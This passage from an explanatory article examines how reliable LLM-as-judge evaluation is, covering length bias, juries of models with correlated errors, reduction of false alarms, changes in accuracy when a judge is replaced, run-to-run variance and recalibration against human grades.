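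The first explanation could be true if good answers tend to look different from bad ones. MT-Bench compares strong models with weak ones, and a strong model may write answers that are both longer and more correct. Voters who cared only about correctness would then seem to prefer longer answers. If the second explanation is right, a judge trained or chosen to match the votes will copy a human bias.

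Researchers could help separate the two explanations by rewriting each MT-Bench answer in a short and a long version with the same content, then having new people vote on all the combinations. If voters kept choosing the same content regardless of length, the original votes probably reflected quality. If they switched to whichever answer was longer, the original votes would be a poor standard for evaluating a judge of correctness.

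### Google's audit and juries of models

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the three-part guidance on auditing judges that Google published in October 2026. A team first runs the judge several times on the same output, since large swings in the score suggest a vague rubric. It then compares the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Finally, it uses several judges, either giving each a single criterion or having at least two different models score the same output.

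Passing the repetition test is only weak evidence in a judge's favour. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), judges checking two personnel applications gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time, but their stated reasons varied more.

According to Lagonsin, Google also suggests that comparing two models' scores can help a team notice when a judge is getting worse, without immediate human review. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. A majority vote is right 89.6% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if they always make the same errors.

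Real juries are often close to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* sampled the same judge several times and measured the correlation between its errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.7, the study's formula gives the jury in the example an accuracy of only 80.5%. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar, and accounting for the correlation reduced the error to 0.8 points.

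Mixing different models did not fully solve the problem, since those juries also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. The models all received the same prompt, and they may share weaknesses from similar training data.

*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) suggests giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. But judges can also agree because they are all correct, and human labels help distinguish shared mistakes from shared accuracy. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes a statistical model that learned each judge's bias from five human-labelled datasets. The statistical model's largest error was 1.2%, about half that of the best jury of 14 models.

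Juries can still help when false alarms are the main problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, checks millions of messages for safety and teaching quality. Only 0.6% of its judges' flags had been correct. The company began to flag a message only if every run of a judge failed it, softened the rubrics, and chose a suitable model for each judge. Together, these changes removed 99% of the false alarms and raised the share of correct flags to 49%.

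The new system still caught every failure in a test set of extreme cases, but such a test would not reveal that a unanimous rule is more likely to miss subtle failures. If a judge has an independent 80% chance of flagging a mild failure on each run, three runs will all flag it only 51% of the time.

### When the judge changes

Teams often replace a judge when a new model comes out, but the newer model may be no more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases as judges. Of 18 comparisons between adjacent sizes or releases, only two showed a reliable improvement, both between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On LLMBar, the larger of these two models raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points from the one before.

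Improvements also depended on the task. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 67.8% on LLMBar but fell from 77.9% to 76.9% on PandaLM. A different model was the best judge on each of the three pairwise datasets. A team therefore can't rely on a new judge's results on somebody else's benchmark.

Even improving the judge can disrupt a series of scores. Suppose the school replaces its judge with one whose specificity is 0.80 instead of 0.60, while sensitivity stays at 0.90. If 60% of essays still deserve to pass, the observed pass rate falls from 70% to 62%, and the school might think its students had become worse. If it applied the old judge's correction to the new pass rate, it would estimate that 44% of essays deserve to pass, instead of 60%.

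The panel doesn't have to relabel the essays when the judge is replaced. Its labels describe the essays rather than the judge, so the school can run the new judge on the same essays and recalculate the two error rates. The school should also score one batch of new work with both judges to find out how much of any change in scores comes from switching judges.

Changes to the surrounding software can matter just as much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, which raised measured accuracy by up to 31.7 points. But the program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a judge's first verdict. It did not save the raw replies, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate. The paper recommends saving these replies and reporting how many the program failed to read.

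Scores can also shift without any announced change. *Smoothing Out LLM Variance for Reliable Enterprise Evals* (Siegel, 2025) reports that results on identical tests at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, differed by up to 15% from one day to the next. Siegel attributes this to how providers batch requests for models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

Regular human checks can catch such shifts. Netflix's judge scored hundreds of thousands of explanations a week during one experiment, and people regrade about 300 a week. If the judge drifts from the human grades, the team recalibrates it. FORSMILE also requires that a person approve any rubric change and that the team can quickly restore the previous version. If a judge normally agrees with people on 90% of items, 300 grades give a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. A fall to 80% would be obvious within a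 week, but the team would need to combine at least three weeks of grades to detect a fall to 88%.
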